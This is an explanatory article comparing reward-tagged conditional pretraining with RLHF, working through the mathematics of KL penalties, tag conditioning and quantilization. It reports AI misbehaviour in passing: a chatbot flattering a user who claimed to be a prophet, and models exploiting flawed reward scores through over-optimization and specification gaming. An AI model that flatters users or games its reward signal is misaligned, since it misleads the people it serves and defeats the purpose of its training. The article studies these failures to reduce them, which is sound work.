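# Conditional pretraining with reward tags compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

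## Text prediction, reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by drawing one piece after another. Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge corpus, most of it from the web. The result is a base model. Later stages change which text the model tends to produce so that, for instance, it answers questions and avoids insults. The best-known way to bring human preferences into those later stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces text, a second program scores it for how much people would like it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

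Another way is to keep the same prediction task and change the text. In conditional training, developers label the corpus with reward tags that record how each piece scored, and later prompt the model with the tag for good text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this from the start of pretraining and found that it cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. They compared tagging with supervised finetuning, which is further next-token training on text chosen for the purpose. The paper does not include a comparison with RLHF, and the group left its reinforcement learning runs out of it.

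### Predicting text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The log-likelihood of a document adds up the logarithms of those probabilities:

log π(x) = Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x is the document and xₜ is its t-th token. The loss is the negative of this sum. Using natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gives the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters over billions of tokens to reduce the total loss.

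That formula does not depend on whether anyone would want the text. Web corpora contain insults and threats, so a model that predicts them well will also produce them. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and those passages can include email addresses or social security numbers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to continue with more low-quality code, even when the user wants something better. This is correct as prediction, because bad code usually follows bad code. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak adds popular falsehoods and viewpoints that the web over-represents to these examples. He attributes the problem to the objective itself, which conflicts with human preferences unless the training text is guaranteed to be what people want from an assistant.

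A base model also does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later training stages, replies to the same prompt in two sentences. The first of these stages is supervised finetuning, which keeps the pretraining loss but trains on examples of questions with good answers, usually computing the loss only on the answers.

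### Turning preferences into a score

Examples of good answers stop being useful when no single answer is right. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results one after the other. Most readers could say which poem they preferred, but hardly any could write down the rule behind their preference.

A reward model substitutes for that missing rule. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, so developers collect a limited number and train a model to stand in for the raters. Because of this inconsistency, raters usually pick the better of two outputs instead of giving a mark out of ten, a scale each rater would use differently.

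Fitting the reward model usually starts from a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

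If two responses have equal scores, raters are predicted to choose either with equal probability. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, raters are predicted to choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so in this example it is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. Gradient descent on many thousands of such pairs raises the scores of the responses raters chose relative to those they rejected.

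Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The differences predict which text a particular group of raters would choose under the conditions in which they worked. Whether the text is true, or good for the person who reads it, affects the scores only to the extent that the raters noticed and cared.

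The term "reward model" covers any program that scores text for preference, including programs that weren't trained on comparisons. Korbak and colleagues used an existing classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal data and a style checker for Python. These programs have narrower targets than a person's overall preference between two answers, which matters when comparing the results with those from chatbots.

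### The RLHF loop

RLHF uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions and receives rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt, the action is normally the whole reply, and the policy is the language model.

Most later work descends from the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, it began with supervised finetuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finished with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. In each round of reinforcement learning, the current model samples a reply to a prompt, and the reward model scores the reply as a whole. An update rule then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring replies less probable. After enough rounds,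 the model produces replies that the starting model seldom gave, and the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training set.

Training a language model only to maximize reward causes problems that a better reward model would not fully fix. Korbak writes that this objective "treats the LM as a policy, not as a generative model". If one text scores highest, the optimal policy produces that text every time. This is a problem even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that gives only one reply, however good. He cites work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which maximizing reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

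The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early recipe from Anthropic, subtracts this penalty from the preference score.

 *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the common motive, which is to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps replies close to the kind of text the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores deserve some trust. With the penalty in place, the quantity to maximize is

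J(π) = E[r(x)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of texts sampled from the current model π, and π₀ is the base model. (In practice π₀ is most often the model after supervised finetuning.) A large β makes drift cheap and a small β makes it expensive. Lambert and Korbak both write β where this formula has 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means a stronger penalty.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, sample texts from the new model, note for each one how many times more probable it is under the new model than under the old, take logarithms, and average:

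KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and only two replies are possible, praise and criticism. The base model gives each half the time. A finetuned model that praises 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and one that always praises has a divergence of 0.69. If the base model praised only one poem in a hundred, the divergence of a model that always praises would be 4.6, because the penalty is steepest for replies that the base model rarely gives.

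Suppose praise earns a reward of 1 and criticism 0, with β = 1 and the even-handed base model. Leaving the model unchanged gives J = 0.50, praising 90 per cent of the time gives 0.53, and always praising gives only 0.31. The best value, 0.62, comes at about 73 per cent praise. With β = 10, the best policy praises more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore determines how far the reward can move the model, and a weak penalty hardly restrains it. The penalty also doesn't correct a bad reward. Lambert describes over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls, as unavoidable when the target is itself a learned model.

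Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same penalized objective without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of replies to increase the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

### Where the training text comes from

Offline training uses a fixed dataset that the model's outputs do not change, so it can only correct mistakes that the dataset's creators anticipated. Pretraining is offline, as are supervised finetuning and DPO in their standard forms. RLHF trains on the model's own samples, so its data change whenever the model does. Korbak credits much of RLHF's effectiveness to this, because training targets the mistakes the model is making at that stage.

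The word "offline" can also describe how the preference data was collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline RLHF" for cases where all the human comparisons were collected beforehand, and "online RLHF" for cases where more are collected during training. Training a model on its own fresh samples against a reward model fitted to old comparisons is therefore offline in that sense, but not in the sense used here.

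### Prediction-like and policy-like

Two labels will do a good deal of work in comparing tagging with RLHF, and each applies in two separate respects.

One difference between systems is how they were trained. Training is prediction-like when its updates raise the probability of text in a given dataset, and policy-like when they raise the probability of the system's own outputs according to the reward those outputs earned. Training can also combine the two, as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, which included a next-token term on pretraining documents to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

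The other respect is how the trained system behaves. Its behaviour is prediction-like if its outputs are best explained as estimates of what text would occur under stated conditions, and policy-like if they are best explained as choices selected because they earned reward. Training history is evidence about which kind of behaviour a system has, but it isn't conclusive. For example, a pure predictor trained on transcripts of ruthless negotiators will write like a ruthless negotiator. An RLHF model trained under a very strong KL penalty will hardly differ from its base model. Korbak goes further and argues that RLHF with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference (updating a prior distribution on evidence) than as reinforcement learning.

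Suppose the chatbot calls a user's rather ordinary poem wonderful. Both a prediction-like and a policy-like reading can explain this same reply. On the prediction-like reading, the conversation resembles many friendly exchanges in which someone shares a poem and the next line is usually kind. On the policy-like reading, raters preferred warm replies, the reward model scored warmth highly, and training made praise more probable because it earned higher reward.

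There is good reason to take the policy-like reading seriously. Lambert reports that after an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such agreement when it gives too much weight to being supportive. But flattery is also common in human writing, so one flattering reply is weak evidence for either reading.

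Changing the context gives more evidence about why a system praises a poem. Suppose the user adds that the poem is for a workshop whose members harshly criticize every draft. Text from such workshops is full of criticism, so a system that predicts likely text should criticize the poem, while one that was rewarded for praise in every context should still praise it. This test isn't conclusive, because raters may have rewarded frankness whenever a user seemed to want it, and a policy trained on those ratings would also criticize the poem.

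RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to reproduce insults and bad code, then trains it not to. Korbak and colleagues doubt that this works well, since large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data. Tagging can use the same scores much earlier, during pretraining. Each score becomes a label in the text the model learns to predict, rather than a reward that training tries to raise.

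## How training on reward-tagged text works

Korbak and colleagues scored and tagged all the text before pretraining began. In their small experiments, they trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

### From a document to a tagged document

Suppose the corpus contains a travel note: "The bus to the coast leaves at nine. The driver is a complete idiot. Bring a coat, because the beach is windy." A sentence splitter cuts it into three segments, each of which gets its own tag. In Python code, each line is a segment. Earlier work had labeled whole documents, and the group found that tagging segments worked substantially better.

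A toxic-comment classifier then scores each sentence. The reward R is the negative of the probability that the sentence is toxic, so it ranges from −1 to 0, and higher is better. Suppose the classifier gives the three sentences toxicity probabilities of 0.0004, 0.97 and 0.0009.

A sentence receives the tag GOOD if its reward is at least a threshold t, and BAD otherwise. In the toxicity experiment the cutoff was a toxicity probability of 0.00056. (The paper prints t as a positive number, although minus a probability can't be positive. The value makes sense only as a cutoff on the probability itself.) The travel note becomes:

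GOOD The bus to the coast leaves at nine. BAD The driver is a complete idiot. BAD Bring a coat, because the beach is windy.

The advice about the coat is harmless, but 0.0009 is above the cutoff, so it shares a tag with the insult.

Training then maximizes the log-likelihood of the whole string. With xⁱ for the i-th sentence and cⁱ for its tag, the objective is

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², c³, x³)

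This expands into one term for each tag and one for each sentence, given everything before it. The model is therefore trained to predict the tags as well as to use them as context. Appendix A of the paper gives no rule for excluding the tags from the loss, and the configuration of *hungry_saha*, the toxicity model that the group released, uses the plain likelihood objective. Korbak and colleagues also list conditional training under the same loss as standard pretraining in the notes to their code.

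Training on the second sentence makes "idiot" more probable after a BAD tag in similar contexts. The model uses the same parameters for text tagged GOOD, so it can also use what it learns from the sentence about drivers or English grammar there. Training does not similarly link GOOD with insults, because an insult follows that tag only when the classifier has made a mistake.

A random 1 per cent of sentences have no tag. The group found that this brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3, which they used as the standard for general ability, with a negligible loss of alignment. They guessed that GPT-3's text, which has no tags, was unlike the training data of a model trained only on tagged text.

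### Generating after the good tag

To generate text, the developers prompt the model with the marker that separates documents, followed by GOOD. The model has learned to predict another tag at the end of each sentence. Because BAD is more common than GOOD in the toxicity corpus, unrestricted sampling would often switch the model to BAD text after a sentence or two.

Korbak and colleagues prevent this by setting the probability of both tags to zero when they generate ordinary prose, so only the opening sentence has its own tag. For code, they block only BAD and let the model write GOOD before each new line. They delete the GOOD tags afterwards.

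When the model generates prose, the second sentence has no tag, although 99 per cent of sentences in training had one. Strictly, the opening GOOD applies only to the first sentence. A perfect predictor would continue with whatever usually follows a very clean sentence, which is mostly more clean text, but a document can turn nasty halfway through. Code generation is closer to the training format because every line can have its own GOOD.

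The position of the tag relative to the user's prompt also varied. In the attacks with adversarial prompts, GOOD came before the prompt. The configuration of *hungry_saha* has a setting that puts the tag after the prompt for a fixed set of provocative openings. The tag then comes directly before the text it is supposed to control, as it did in training.

### What the bad tag means

The group tried several thresholds and kept the one that best combined low misalignment scores with closeness to GPT-3. For personal data and code style, the chosen threshold was zero, so a single detected item or style violation made a segment BAD. The personal-data detector also flags names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence about the mayor of Lyon can be tagged BAD without revealing anything private.

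For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues tagged only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences GOOD and the remaining 95 per cent BAD, according to a comment they left under their post on the paper. A BAD tag therefore means only that a sentence was not among the safest, and most sentences with that tag are unobjectionable.

The BAD tag is a weak sign of toxicity. Suppose one sentence in a hundred is an insult and every insult is tagged BAD. Insults then make up 1.05 per cent of BAD text, against 1 per cent of the corpus. A model prompted with BAD should therefore be about as rude as a model trained without tags, and almost all the steering comes from GOOD. The same comment reports that models do tend to write toxic text after BAD, but gives no rate to compare with this estimate.

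One reader of the post worried that a released model would contain a switch for bad behaviour, and proposed deleting the BAD token before release. A reply added that developers could also block the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the tag. The cutoff is so strict that BAD covers more than the very worst text, which makes the switch less dangerous than its name suggests. The concern would be greater if a developer tagged only the worst 1 per cent of text as BAD.

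### Four other ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with four other objectives that use the same reward model. The simplest is filtering, which drops whole documents:

L(x) = log π(x) if the average of R over the document exceeds t, and 0 otherwise

The travel note has an average toxicity of 0.32, far above the filter's cutoff of 0.00078, so the filter removes the bus timetable along with the insult. Even a long document can be removed because of one sentence. If one sentence in a hundred scores 0.97 and the rest score 0.0004, the average is still 0.010 and the filter removes all hundred. According to the group's comment, filtering kept the best-scoring 25 per cent, and the model trained on that quarter about four times to use the same training budget.

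Other filters have removed less text, but the loss grows quickly as the cutoff gets stricter. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) removed web documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents, respectively.

Unlikelihood training keeps the insult and trains against it. A segment above the threshold contributes its ordinary log-likelihood. A segment at or below it contributes

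α Σⱼ log(1 − π(xⁱⱼ | earlier tokens))

where xⁱⱼ is the j-th token of the segment and α sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes down the probability of every token in "The driver is a complete idiot", including "the" and "is". It also pushes hardest on confident predictions. If the model gave "is" a probability of 0.5, that token's term is −0.69; if it gave "idiot" 0.02, the term is −0.02. The innocent words of an insult are often the predictable ones, so they can take most of the punishment.

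Reward-weighted regression (RWR) goes on imitating every sentence, but gives bad ones less weight:

L(x) = Σᵢ log π(xⁱ | earlier segments) · exp(R(xⁱ)/τ)

The constant τ controls how sharply the weight falls as reward falls. The toxicity run used τ = 1, which gives the clean bus sentence a weight of 0.9996 and the insult a weight of 0.38. The model is still trained to copy the insult, but less strongly. The personal-data run used τ = 10 and a reward equal to minus the number of detected items per character. A 60-character sentence with two phone numbers then has a weight of 0.997. Training with weights this close to 1 is practically standard pretraining, so the run would probably behave similarly.

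Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) asks whether a sentence was better or worse than expected. A small extra layer on the language model, the value head, estimates at each token what reward V the segment will get. The advantage is A = R − V, and training maximizes

λ Σᵢ Σⱼ log π(xⁱⱼ | earlier tokens) · exp(A/τ) − (1 − λ) Σᵢ Σⱼ (V − R(xⁱ))²

The second sum trains the value head, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. The toxicity run used τ = 1. If the value head expects a reward of −0.02 when the sentence about the driver begins, the advantage is −0.95 and the weight is 0.39. Once the model has read "The driver is a complete", the expected reward may have fallen to −0.6, which would give "idiot" a weight of 0.69. An insult therefore loses little weight if the value head predicted it. In a document made up almost entirely of insults, AWR would train the model on most of them at nearly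 full weight and give extra weight to the occasional civil sentence.

Tagging keeps toxic text in training at full weight but conditions it on a BAD tag. A standard model learns one distribution that mixes clean and toxic text, while a tagged model learns a distribution for each tag, and generation uses only the GOOD one. Korbak and colleagues describe this as separating the learning of representations from generation. To predict BAD text well, the model has to represent its content, including what makes it bad, and that knowledge can help it avoid such text after a GOOD tag. Filtering removes the text from which the model would learn this, and reward-weighted regression (RWR) provides no tag to specify which kind of text is wanted. The experiments on the three tasks test how much this matters in practice.

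### From control codes to rewards

Researchers put labels in front of text before they used such labels for human preferences. CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019, was conditioned on control codes. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes these codes as derived from the structure of the data, such as its domain or date. The codes recorded where a text came from but did not rate it.

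The idea of conditioning on a reward came from reinforcement learning. Many earlier methods learn to predict the reward each action will bring, then choose the action with the best prediction. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which takes the desired reward as an input and trains the system to output an action to match. The decision transformer (2021) applied this approach using the kind of network used in language models. It is trained on recorded sequences of rewards, states and actions. To use it, the developer supplies a high reward and samples an action.

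Korbak and colleagues compare the tag to a reward and the sentence to an action. A user can set a numerical reward higher than any in the recorded data, and the model then has to extrapolate. In the two-tag version, the GOOD tag only lets a user request text like the text that already carries it.

### Partial tags and source labels

Google trained PaLM 2, a large commercial language model released in 2023, with control tokens for toxicity. Korbak and colleagues cite its good results from tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. Hardly anyone outside Google can build on this work because key details are missing. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, notes that Google used a public toxicity classifier but did not report the unit of text it scored or the threshold it applied, and gave too few details about the control tokens.

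Source labels don't require a reward model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address, for example en.wikipedia.org, in front of it during the first 90 per cent of training. They compute the loss only on the document, because preliminary runs that also trained on the address did slightly worse. The last 10 per cent of training uses plain text, because a model trained only on documents with addresses performs badly when the address is missing. This "cooldown" serves roughly the same purpose as the untagged 1 per cent of sentences in the earlier study.

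With this method, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion, though each configuration was run only once. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the label mainly helps the model group documents from the same source. The addresses also steer generation. Without worked examples, the model answered 60.9 per cent of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The Wikipedia address cut toxic output several-fold because the model had learned what Wikipedia is like, even though nobody had scored the pages for toxicity.

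Whether a quality label speeds up learning seems to depend on how fine-grained it is. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a gain from web addresses but none from quality scores or topic labels. Fan and colleagues then tried finer scores. A quality score rounded to three levels made no noticeable difference, but with a score reported to a tenth of a point, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched standard training on 100 billion. The effect is modest, since final benchmark averages differed by less than one point. GOOD and BAD tags are coarser than the three-level score that failed, so there is little reason to expect them to make pretraining faster.

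Labels can also have a drawback. In experiments on artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. The paper suggests that a model that is always given a document's type gets worse at inferring it from a few words.

### Predicting a tag instead of obeying it

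In Gao and colleagues' method, the label comes before the text and is excluded from the loss, so the model conditions on it but isn't trained to predict it. Fan and colleagues instead put the label after the document and train the model to predict it. The label can't influence the text before it, but the model has to assess that text to predict the label. Appending the coarse quality score, which had been useless in front of the document, let a model reach the 100-billion-token standard after 80 billion tokens. GOOD and BAD tags combine the two roles, because the model predicts each tag as a forecast of the coming sentence and then conditions on it when predicting that sentence.

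In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) base a safety method on the model's ability to predict a tag. They score web text for harmfulness and insert the same warning tag at a random 5 per cent of positions in unsafe passages. Safe text never contains the tag, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model learns to expect it only in harmful text, where it can appear at any point. When they later train the model to follow instructions, they include a small share of tagged examples so that it retains this association.

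Maini and colleagues leave the warning tag out of the prompt and generate text with a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Before that last step, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the warning tag would follow each extended text and discards the half for which the tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable texts from the other half.

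Suppose the text so far is "The driver is a complete", and there is room to keep one continuation.

| Next word | Probability | Probability that the tag follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0.045 | discarded |
| fool | 0.20 | 0.040 | discarded |
| professional | 0.15 | 0.001 | kept |
| stranger | 0.10 | 0.002 | passes the filter, but less probable |

The tag probabilities are small even for the insults. Since the tag fills about one position in twenty of unsafe text, a well-trained model that was certain the passage was harmful would still give the tag a probability of only about 0.05. This doesn't affect the search, which only ranks the candidates. But because it only ranks them, it keeps half and discards half even when all of them are harmless or all of them are harmful. It also has to run the model once more for every candidate.

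A model trained with GOOD and BAD tags has to be prompted with the GOOD tag to produce good text. With the harmfulness tag, safe text is left untagged in training, so it is the default, and the tag works as a built-in detector of harmful text. The model with the harmfulness tag was also trained on rewritten and synthetic data, so its safety tests are evidence about the whole training recipe more than about the tag.

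### The cost of labelling a corpus

Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring billions of sentences takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the reward model can be much smaller than the model being trained and can run at low numerical precision. In their toxicity experiment, however, both models had 124 million parameters. For models of equal size, training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as scoring, because it also involves a backward pass, so labelling would have added about a third to the compute for one run. The same classifier would add about 0.6 per cent to the compute for training a model with 7 billion parameters.

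The labels can also be reused, because the corpus is fixed and its scores stay valid for every later model that trains on it. A developer who has stored the raw scores can change the threshold without running the classifier again. In RLHF, each run generates new text that can't be scored in advance. Korbak and colleagues consider the reuse of scores an advantage of tagging, though they concede that tagging typically needs many more calls to the reward model than RLHF does.

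A tagged corpus can't be reused when the preference changes. A developer who decides that the toxicity classifier was too strict must score the corpus again and pretrain a new model, whereas RLHF could start again from the same base model. One reader of the group's post suggested first developing the reward model on finetuning runs that used little compute, and tagging a whole corpus only once the reward model worked well.

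## Conditioning on a good tag and maximizing reward: the mathematics

Tagging and RLHF can start from the same scores. A tagged model that has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and an RLHF model that has maximized its objective each sample from a distribution with a short formula. For one kind of tag, the two formulas are identical.

Below, p(x) is the probability of text x in the corpus without its tags, and R(x) is the score of x. A perfectly trained base model would assign x the same probability, so p replaces π₀ in the RLHF objective.

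### The distribution after a good tag

Draw a text at random from the corpus together with its tag. The probability of getting text x with the tag GOOD is p(x) · p(good | x). It is also p(good) · p(x | good). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(good) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

A model trained on tagged text and prompted with GOOD approximates the left-hand side. The denominator is the share of the corpus that has the tag.

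A hard tag marks a text as good if its score passes a threshold, so p(good | x) is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest. Conditioning on the tag gives failing texts probability zero and multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor, 1/p(good). Passing texts therefore keep their relative odds. If two polite greetings both pass and one is three times as common as the other in the corpus, it is still three times as common after conditioning, even when the rarer one has a much higher score.

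### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The quantity to maximize was the average reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = E[R(x)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ p)

Multiply by β, write out the divergence, and put both terms under one sum:

βJ(π) = −Σₓ π(x) log( π(x) / (p(x) · exp(βR(x))) )

The product p(x) · exp(βR(x)) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum, and define

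π\*(x) = p(x) · exp(βR(x)) / Z

Substituting this into the line above gives

βJ(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to bring π closer to π\* in KL divergence. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only optimum.

In the poem example, the base model gives praise a probability of 0.5, the reward for praise is 1, and β = 1. The formula then gives praise a probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.73, which matches the probability that gave the best value earlier. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, the full record of one run.

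### The tag that makes them equal

Both formulas multiply p(x) by something and rescale. Conditioning multiplies by p(good | x), and RLHF by exp(βR(x)). They agree if the first is proportional to the second. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the scores have to be measured from the highest one, Rmax:

p(good | x) = exp(β(R(x) − Rmax))

Substituting this into Bayes' rule cancels the constant exp(−βRmax) and leaves π\*. In practice the tag would be noisy, because the developer would toss a weighted coin for each text to decide whether to tag it GOOD. The highest-scoring text would always get the tag, and with β = 1 a text that scores one point lower would get it 37 per cent of the time. The construction works only if there is a highest score.

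The argument comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They assume that rewards are never above zero, which removes the need for Rmax, and introduce a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(R(x)). In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a text is inoffensive, so the variable is "yes" with exactly that probability. The insult in the travel note has a toxicity of 0.97, so this scheme would tag it GOOD 3 per cent of the time. It would tag the advice about the coat GOOD 99.9 per cent of the time. The hard tag used in the 2023 experiments marked both BAD.

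The 2022 paper also covers hard tags. For a dialogue system that must never curse, it proposes setting the probability of every text with a curse to zero and leaving the others at their base odds. On this view, a developer decides separately which distribution to aim for and how to approximate it. RLHF is one method of approximation. Another is rejection sampling, in which the developer draws texts from the base model, tosses the coin for each, and keeps only those that come up GOOD.

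Conditioning on a hard tag is also a limiting case of RLHF. If passing texts get a reward of 1, failing texts get 0, and a tenth of the corpus passes, the RLHF optimum produces passing text 94 per cent of the time at β = 5 and 99.96 per cent at β = 10. As β grows, it approaches p(x | good). The two methods' targets can therefore differ because one method was given a pass/fail signal and the other a continuous reward, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

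The penalty can't be zero, though. The forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* shows samples from a model trained with no penalty and a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model converged on text that mentions Paris as often as possible, even though further mentions added no reward. Conditioning on the word would have kept the many ordinary sentences that contain it.

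Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that RLHF works because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward, since reward maximization alone leads to collapse and other methods of fitting a distribution work well without it. One reader of the forum version objected that the optimal action is usually not random, so a developer who wants variety should reward variety, and that staying close to web text is "more of a hack". Another answered that good feedback on hard questions may never exist, and that staying close to existing text would then protect against bad feedback. The algebra holds whether or not the scores are correct, so it can't settle this disagreement.

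### Four continuations

Suppose a prompt has four possible continuations. The hard tag marks those that score 2 or more. The last two columns give the RLHF optimum.

| Continuation | Score | Base model | Hard tag | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.003 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.010 |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| D | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.416 | 0.966 |
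| Average score | | 0.53 | 2.30 | 2.68 | 4.88 |

The hard tag covers a tenth of the text, so conditioning on it multiplies the probabilities of C and D by ten, and C remains nine times as likely as D. For RLHF at β = 1, D's weight is 0.01 · e⁵ = 1.48. The four weights add up to 3.56, so D's probability is 1.48 / 3.56 = 0.42. At β = 2, it rises to 0.97.

The noisy tag that reproduces the β = 1 column always marks D, and marks C 5 per cent of the time, B 1.8 per cent and A 0.7 per cent. In total, it marks 2.4 per cent of the text. Although A seldom gets the tag, it is so common that it makes up a sixth of the tagged text. The tag for β = 2 marks 1.0 per cent of the text, only slightly more than D's share.

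If the scores are right, RLHF at β = 1 does better here than the hard tag, with a higher average score and a smaller divergence from the base model (1.41 against 2.30). The hard tag's divergence comes entirely from excluding A and B, and it doesn't favor the higher-scoring of C and D.

### When the highest score is a mistake

Now suppose the reward model is wrong about D, whose true value is −5. An error is most likely on D because it is the least typical of the four under the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that choosing text by a learned score is vulnerable when the score is accurate only on the base model's typical samples. The true averages are then 0.43 for the base model, 1.30 for the hard tag, −1.48 for RLHF at β = 1 and −4.78 at β = 2.

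A stronger penalty helps only a little in this example. The true average under RLHF peaks at about 0.45, near β = 0.15. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same exponential reweighting by a flawed score, alongside methods that pick the best of many samples, and calls such a turning point a hacking threshold. Experiments are needed to measure how far real language models exploit real reward models.

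The hard tag limits the damage because p(good | x) is at most 1, so that

p(x | good) ≤ p(x) / p(good)

When a tenth of the text is tagged good, conditioning on the tag can make a continuation at most ten times as probable as before, however large the reward model's mistake. If the reward model had given D a score of 10, the hard tag would still leave D's probability at 0.10, while RLHF at β = 1 would raise it to 0.99. The inequality also holds for the noisy tag, but p(good) is only 0.024 there, so the limit is a factor of 42, and D's probability rises by that full factor.

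Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed this protection, under the name quantilization, for AI systems whose goals leave out things that people care about. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Carey (2019) states the exact rule in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* A q-quantilizer gives each action above the cutoff its base probability divided by q, the action at the cutoff whatever probability remains, and all other actions zero. The hard tag in the table is a 0.1-quantilizer. A 0.05-quantilizer would choose D with probability 0.20 and C with probability 0.80, and a 0.01-quantilizer would always choose D, as a maximizer would.

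The limit on probabilities means that if each text does some hidden, non-negative amount of harm, the average harm after the tag is at most 1/p(good) times the average in the base model. Taylor also proved that no strategy that meets this limit for every possible hidden harm achieves a higher score than quantilization. RLHF at its optimum instead achieves the highest score for a given average divergence. A developer who trusts the scores would prefer RLHF's guarantee, while one who fears rare, large errors would prefer quantilization's.

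Carey shows that the guarantee holds when the score overrates bad actions, but that plain imitation or plain maximization has the better worst case when the score may underrate good ones. He also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which he trained by imitating only the best-scoring human attempts, beat the maximizer in all three games. Compared with imitation of all the attempts, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game was clearly better, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

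*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) bounds how much true reward an agent loses if it chooses at random among all states whose observed reward passes a high threshold. If at most 0.1 per cent of states have corrupt rewards, the agent loses no more than about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

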